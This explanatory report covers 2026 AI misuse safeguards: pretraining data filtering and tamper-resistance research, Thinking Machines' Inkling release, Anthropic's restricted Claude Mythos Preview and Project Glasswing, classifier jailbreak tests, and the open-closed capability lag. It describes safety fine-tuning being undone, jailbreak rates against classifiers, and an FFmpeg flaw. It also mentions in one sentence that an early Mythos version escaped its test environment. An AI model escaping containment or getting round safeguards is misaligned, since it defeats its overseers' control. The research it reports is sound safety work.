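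2. A small classifier, which the team had trained on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and judged whether they were really about the unwanted subject.

The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team could also skip the classifier and delete everything the word search caught, but this removed far more harmless scientific text.

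The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the data and the others on filtered data, with other text replacing what the filter had removed. The strictest filter used only the word search and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on WMDP-Bio, while their other abilities showed no decline.

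The team trained the models further on text about biological threats to test how long the filtering would stay effective. It stayed effective for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best existing protections added after training. This is strong evidence that it is harder to teach a model knowledge it never learned than to bring back knowledge that was suppressed.

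The experiment is weaker evidence about the large models that cause most concern. Even the unfiltered model answered only 50% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%, and it was much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of the original training text, so the experiment does not show what an attacker with a million dollars could achieve.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use hazardous knowledge when a search tool or the user supplied it. Filtering can also fail if someone has the missing data and can train the model on it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person without expertise in biology who used an AI coding agent to retrain a model of genetic data, which undid its developers' safety measures. Coding agents therefore lower the skill an attacker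 needs, and amateurs may soon be able to remove safeguards that only experts could remove in 2025.

OpenAI's own experience with filtering was discouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well on general tests and was trained on about twice as much biology text. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did no worse on biology than its general ability would predict.

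The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI halved some of its biology data, while O'Brien's team tried to remove an entire subject. OpenAI also compared two models that differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien's team compared models that differed only in their training data. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien still found it hard to reconcile OpenAI's result with the positive ones, and called for open research on how the effect changes as models get larger.

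One reader replied that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge could not be very intelligent, because a general intelligence would work out the missing parts from ordinary chemistry and biology. The objection hardly matters for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, but it could matter a great deal for one a hundred times as large, and nobody has published an experiment like O'Brien's at that size. It is less convincing for facts that come only from experiments, such as how a particular organism behaves, since a model cannot deduce them.

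Later research has tried to make filters more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could keep the harmless parts of a scientific paper in the training data. They reported that such filtering could work despite mistakes in the labels if the developer used enough computing power for pretraining, and that developers could still train the filtered models to behave properly when the forbidden subject came up. Thinking Machines considers reliable filtering of very large text collections an unsolved problem. Predicting what a single document will teach a model is difficult, and few people have the expertise to label dangerous material correctly.

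### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to leave the knowledge in place and try to make the model hard to retrain. Researchers simulate an attacker during training and adjust the weights so that the attacker's changes have less effect. If this worked reliably, a developer could publish a capable model whose refusals would survive retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed existing hardening methods and found that attackers could consistently undo them in a few hundred training steps or fewer. The team left one well-known method, TAR, out of its experiments because it took a lot of compute to apply, resisted retraining poorly, and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

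The team also tested two other defenses. Circuit breaking prevents a model's usual internal patterns of activity from forming when it processes harmful text, while preserving the patterns for harmless text. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that would normally produce bad answers, and trains the model to behave well anyway. Combining the two worked about as well as circuit breaking alone, with somewhat better resistance to certain hostile prompts. Neither circuit breaking alone nor the combination withstood retraining by an attacker nearly as well as filtering did.

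Circuit breaking made models less able to use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, which filtering could not do, so the two together gave better protection than either alone. But no defence or combination that the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with the missing information.

These methods are also hard to compare, because researchers test them with different data and against different attacks. A model may resist every attack its developer thought of and still fail against a new one. Thinking Machines would therefore judge a method by how it performs against attacks the developer did not use in training. The company also wants protections that survive ordinary fine-tuning.

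Wallace and colleagues expected that once open models approached High, releasing them safely would probably require a way to stop users from training them for certain tasks, as well as better defences in wider society.

### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialised facts, many of which appear in a fairly small and recognisable set of papers. A developer can remove those papers from the training data and still have a model that writes good prose and code and knows ordinary biology.

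Hacking has no such separate body of training material. To find a security flaw or fix an ordinary bug, a model must read code closely, understand what it does and notice what the programmer overlooked. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a capable hacker by teaching the model to program well. Deleting the programming material too would leave a model that few businesses would want.

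The gpt-oss results fit this explanation. Extra biology training made the model better at biology, but hacking practice barely improved its hacking, because its main problems there were poor planning and careless use of tools. Developers are trying to fix those problems for ordinary customers, so a general improvement in software agents can make a model better at hacking even if its developer never trained it to hack.

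Training material for programming is also easy to get. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that developers can improve a model's coding considerably with public data, such as the code on GitHub. It therefore expects open models to stay fairly close to the best closed ones in narrow areas of coding, but is less certain how much private expertise went into Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that current training methods favor skills whose results are easy to check, such as programming.

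The same analysis notes that an entire cyberattack can take place online. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a model cannot provide. Filtering works best in biology, which already has more physical obstacles, and developers have the weakest protection in cybersecurity, where a model can do the most harm by itself.

Defensive skills may still be partly separable from offensive ones. Thinking Machines suggests that detecting attacks and strengthening systems help defenders more, while exploiting flaws and avoiding detection help attackers more. It proposes training a model in the defensive skills and then measuring how much defenders and attackers each gain. The researchers would also need to check whether any advantage for defenders survived an attacker's retraining. Thinking Machines presents this as a hypothesis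 for others to test.

### How Thinking Machines decides

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026, and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. The next day, the company explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and Thinking Machines cited that model's ability to find and exploit flaws as a reason not to release weights indiscriminately.

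In the first part of its procedure, the company assesses which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. In the second, it assesses the world it would release the model into. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and if researchers have already used similar models to build better defences.

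The right decision about whether to publish can therefore change without any change to the model. Thinking Machines says it may hold a model back and publish it after defences have improved. The other approaches to testing described above do not provide for this, because they measure only models.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that the second part creates a difficulty. Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but each extension of access also lets in more potential misusers. The company proposes to widen access in stages, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each one. It could begin with vetted defenders, offer the model through an API that it monitors, or let customers fine-tune it on the company's own machines. It says the stages must move quickly because defensive lessons from an old model soon lose their value. Z.ai held back the weights of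 GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026, which is short even for a process meant to move quickly.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) had proposed something similar in February, with several tiers of openness and decisions that depend on demonstrated safety. Both schemes require someone to decide how much evidence is enough. Thinking Machines made that decision itself for Inkling. The company had a commercial interest in the decision, since it sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models, and had designed Inkling largely as a base for fine-tuning, as Willison noted. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) pointed out that the company might still keep later models closed.

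The company tested Inkling in three ways. Its own staff measured what the model knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could put that knowledge to use. They also gave it harmful requests alongside harmless ones that looked similar, in text, images and sound and in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested it before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including children.
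- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew when it was being tested.

Finally, the company fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case abilities, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether harmful abilities might be easier to use because Inkling can handle images and sound or is easy to customise. OpenAI had looked almost entirely at test scores, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a model could also add risk by being easier to fine-tune or run.

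### What developers publish about their tests

The conclusion about Inkling is plausible. Open models such as GLM-5.2 were already better at programming, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with suppressed refusals but gives no scores for them, or for any test of weapons knowledge or hacking. Its safety figures cover only how the released model responds to harmful requests and to harmless ones that resemble them.

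| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |

Higher is better in every column. On StrongREJECT, all nine models that the company compared scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the test hardly distinguishes them. But on FORTRESS, DeepSeek V4-Pro was much easier to talk into harmful answers than Inkling. This difference is useful to a business choosing a model for a public chatbot, but matters little to an attacker who intends to remove the refusals.

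Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the safety section of the larger Inkling model's card nearly word for word and reaches the same conclusion. Yet Inkling-Small scores 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with Inkling's 77.6%. In compressed form it needs 180 GB of memory instead of 600 GB. That difference deserved a separate discussion under the company's own procedure, which covers how accessible a model is.

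Both cards recommend that businesses add filters for harmful requests and answers, because the models sometimes comply when a request is indirect or framed as role-play. This is sensible advice for honest users. OpenAI's publication on gpt-oss was more informative for judging the release, because it described the attacker, named the comparison models and reported the tests on which the altered model did well.

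Independent testers could fill some of the gaps, but they often have to wait until the weights are published. When Moonshot AI announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July 2026, AISI planned to run its cybersecurity tests after the release, too late to influence the decision to publish.

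## April to June 2026: Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 partly because extra training had failed to make it a good hacker. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it considered too good at hacking for general sale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to break into software, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision.

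### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where mistakes might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

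Anthropic used this method to find zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. In one common format, each frame of video consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, and FFmpeg's programmers used that last number to mean "no slice". This normally does no harm because real videos have only a handful of slices per frame. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so that the last one has the same number as "no slice". FFmpeg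 then treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbour and writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical because it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Mythos Preview outperformed Anthropic's earlier models most at writing exploits. The researchers tested it on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had patched. They also ran it on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next).

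| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for the Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes at grades 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at grade 5, on fully patched programs | 0 | 10 |

Opus 4.6 had needed several hundred attempts to produce its two Firefox exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not write a working exploit for it.

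In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it and had worried them more than its ability to find flaws. The model's disposition also mattered in the testing, since an early version had escaped from its test environment.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws it published a hash, a short code computed from a document, so that anyone can later confirm the company had the document at the time. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the same severity rating as the model.

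### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

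In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete.

Ten attempts with each version are too few to measure the improvement well. If the versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would still have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

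The simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-run company because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against good defences. The results are also a poor guide to how often attackers would choose to use such a model, which depends on their alternatives.

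The research institute Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI said some people had thought the two models equally good partly because of tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

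Most of those tests measure how well a model writes exploits, so the index is good evidence of that skill. The index isn't fully independent of Anthropic, which ran some of the tests and supported the development of two others.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations publicly recorded and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But these organisations were also spending much more on the search, and Anthropic paid for a large part of it. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

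### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners:

- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

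Partners were to use the model for defence, mainly on their own systems and on open-source code, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, promised a public report within 90 days, and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

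In its first update, on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic said that in its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

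| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that went to the projects unchecked, because their maintainers had asked for them straight away.

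About 91% of the flaws checked were genuine, which is solid evidence that the model finds real flaws. The evidence for its severity ratings is weaker. The reviewers kept the high or critical rating for 69% of the genuine flaws, a lower share than April's small sample had suggested. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger with those given by the software's maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but they also know better than a hired reviewer whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

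### Whether similar models will spread

Anthropic's case for Glasswing depends on the premises that similar models will soon spread, that defenders can make good use of a few months' lead, and that they can fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. The AISI results already supported the forecast about other developers' models, as GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested.

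Critics objected that much of the capability had spread before Anthropic announced anything. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. According to VulnCheck, AISLE had found one flaw, in the encryption library OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

Mythos Preview flagged five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Only one turned out to be a real vulnerability, and it was of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

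The objection holds for code that other AI tools have already searched thoroughly, but most software hasn't been searched this way. Recognising a flaw is also much easier than finding it in a large program. The objection doesn't apply to exploit writing, where Epoch AI found the clearest advance. An attacker with a list of flaws is far more dangerous if they can also write exploits.

### Whether the right defenders got the lead

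A head start helps only if the people who have it can protect everyone else. Large technology companies are a sensible choice because a fix in an operating system or a browser reaches everyone who installs the update. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

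Even so, only about 200 organisations had access, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need it. A hospital that depends on custom software gains little when Microsoft fixes Windows. Smaller security companies also had to compete with rivals that could use the better model.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The company declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not judge the choice. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called Glasswing an "enterprise moat" and noted that Anthropic had just filed a confidential draft for a stock-market listing. A commercial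 motive is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to review the selection, though it does not make the selection wrong. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

Open-source maintainers were the hardest group to help, because many are volunteers. The Linux Foundation, a partner that also channelled $2.5 million of Anthropic's donations, presented the programme as relief for maintainers in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Within weeks, some maintainers were asking Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they had no time to write the patches.

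### Whether fixes can keep up

This is the weakest of the three premises, and Anthropic did not claim that it held yet. Carlini and colleagues compared language models with fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but which now mostly help defenders. They expected the same outcome in the long run, but thought attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers released such models carelessly. Three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, were gloomier about the near future. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, they concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

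In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was struck by how few of the flaws had patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objected that the company asked people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic's answers were that projects normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that most of that time had not yet passed, and that publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The later figures were therefore a better test of how many flaws would be patched.

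By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and 629 patches. The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At the average pace of those five months, patching the rest would take nearly four years.

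That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic misses some patches that projects make without announcing them, and some reports will prove mistaken. The data are also inconsistent. When Garrity looked in September, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. But with any plausible correction, six months would still be too short to fix most of the flaws the model had found.

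Companies did much better at patching their own code, which does not require persuading a volunteer to look at a report. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release.

Publishing a fix is risky during the patch gap, before the fix is widely installed, because Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working exploits. Keeping a flaw secret and unpatched is also risky. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic told them, so other people had evidently found these flaws independently, and attackers could do the same.

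Such a head start can thus protect the best-staffed organisations and the most widely used programs, but it does much less for the rest. Epoch AI thought that if such a model became generally available, everyone would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class in two forms. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic said both used the same underlying model, which it rated as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger and sold at less than half the price.

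Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. As late as 2 June, the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. A week later it called its own robust enough for general release. The new safeguards may have passed their last tests that week, but no outsider had set the standard they had to meet.

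Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry, and when someone appears to be collecting answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch.

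The company later set out how the classifiers divide work on cybersecurity.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, data theft, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, simulated attacks on a client, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow much of it, but block a large part as a precaution |
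| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, responding to an attack | Allow |

The second category includes much of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic explained that a legitimate test differs from a crime only in who is doing it and whether they are authorised, and that a classifier cannot determine either from the text of a request. Fable 5 therefore blocks these requests for all users, and Mythos 5 is for people Anthropic has checked.

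The arrangement works only if the classifiers are hard to trick. SC Media reported that about 100,000 attempts over some 1,000 hours in a public contest produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked for a single task. In an internal test, an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks in that test were simple. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing, which suggests a patient attacker might get further. Anthropic thought it probably could not prevent all such jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect. To do so, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

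This arrangement fell between withholding a model and publishing it. Ordinary users got nearly all of the model's abilities in programming and office work, though not in biology or chemistry, and vetted defenders also got its hacking skills. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had moved towards giving everyone the weights, whereas Anthropic's stages only widen who may use which abilities, and the weights stay on machines the company controls. A developer of an open-weight model cannot copy the arrangement, because users can run the model without the classifiers. The arrangement also depends on whoever controls access. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models, which the company later restored.

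OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for a similar two-tier system. Anthropic widened its own system in stages. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers secure their software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that Claude Security began using Mythos 5 for its scans the same month, so customers could benefit from the model without directing it themselves. From 6 October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, and the Glasswing partners moved into a level called Specialized Access.

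What Anthropic lets the public do with Fable 5 depends on what other models can do. Fable 5 may help find a flaw that many available models could also find, since refusing would protect nobody, but it should not find one that only it can. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would not matter today because every scanner detects the flaw. This reasoning applies the marginal-risk test to single requests, so Anthropic has less reason to block flaw-finding in Fable 5 as open-weight models get better at it.

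## How far open models trailed closed ones during 2026

Restricting a model such as Claude Mythos Preview protects people only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Estimates of this delay, the capability lag, ranged from about two to ten months in 2026, mainly because researchers used different tests and rules for deciding when an open model had caught up.

### How to calculate the lag

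A researcher takes an open model's score on some test, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counts the time between the two releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the programmer yaroslavvb wrote the rule as

gap = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score or a higher one.

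*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score for comparing models over time. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. It scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

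The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. The average lag over a whole period is therefore longer than the average lag on release days.

The number of days also does not measure how much better the leading closed model is. On 3 December, the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

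### Estimates from general tests

Epoch AI calculated the average lag of open models behind closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the open model as having caught up with the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

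The average lag under this rule was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher estimated score. The four-month figure counts some open models as caught up when they were probably still behind but the gap could not be proven. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

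Epoch AI gave two reasons why the true gap might be larger. Developers of closed models do not always release their best ones, and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests.

In *How far behind are open models?*, the team that runs WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning tasks, measured the second effect. They used 17 tests, 8 of them private, and set thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. Across about 110 of these crossings, open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

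The figure for private tests may be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. Some of the tests were also not fully private, and the clearest leaks would have helped closed models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar contrast with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two programming tests. SWE-bench Verified is public and consists of real faults in well-known programs. PortBench is private and tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

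| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87.1% | 60.7% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Secrecy may not explain all of the difference, because the two tests measure different skills, but the wider gap on the private test is a good reason to distrust a developer's own comparison. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of about two months at most. But on a private programming test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6, a model more than four months older.

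Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is closing. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and had grown since. In Raschka's figures for Chinese flagship models, the gap shrank from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. He used one index and a few well-known releases, so his figures are weaker evidence of a trend, but they extend much later into 2026.

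### Estimates for hacking

For decisions like Anthropic's, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the lag in general ability. AISI published its first estimate of the hacking lag in July 2026, after testing DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 in two ways.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking a code or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 called for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

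AISI judged V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, placed V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If that is right, the lag is still about five months by the usual measure, which counts from the release of the first closed model to perform at least as well. But GPT-5, which V4-Pro had clearly overtaken, was more than eight months older than V4-Pro.

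AISI's other test used its simulated company networks. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of the long task.

From these results, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months overall, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro barely fits the new range. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than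 short tasks.

CAISI reached a similar figure by a different method. It assumes that each model has one level of ability, θ, and each task one level of difficulty, δ. The chance that model *i* completes task *j* is then

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the values that best fit all its results, so it can compare models that have not attempted exactly the same tasks. By this method, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six. NIST (2026), the agency that CAISI belongs to, released the assessment on 17 July, a month after the weights.

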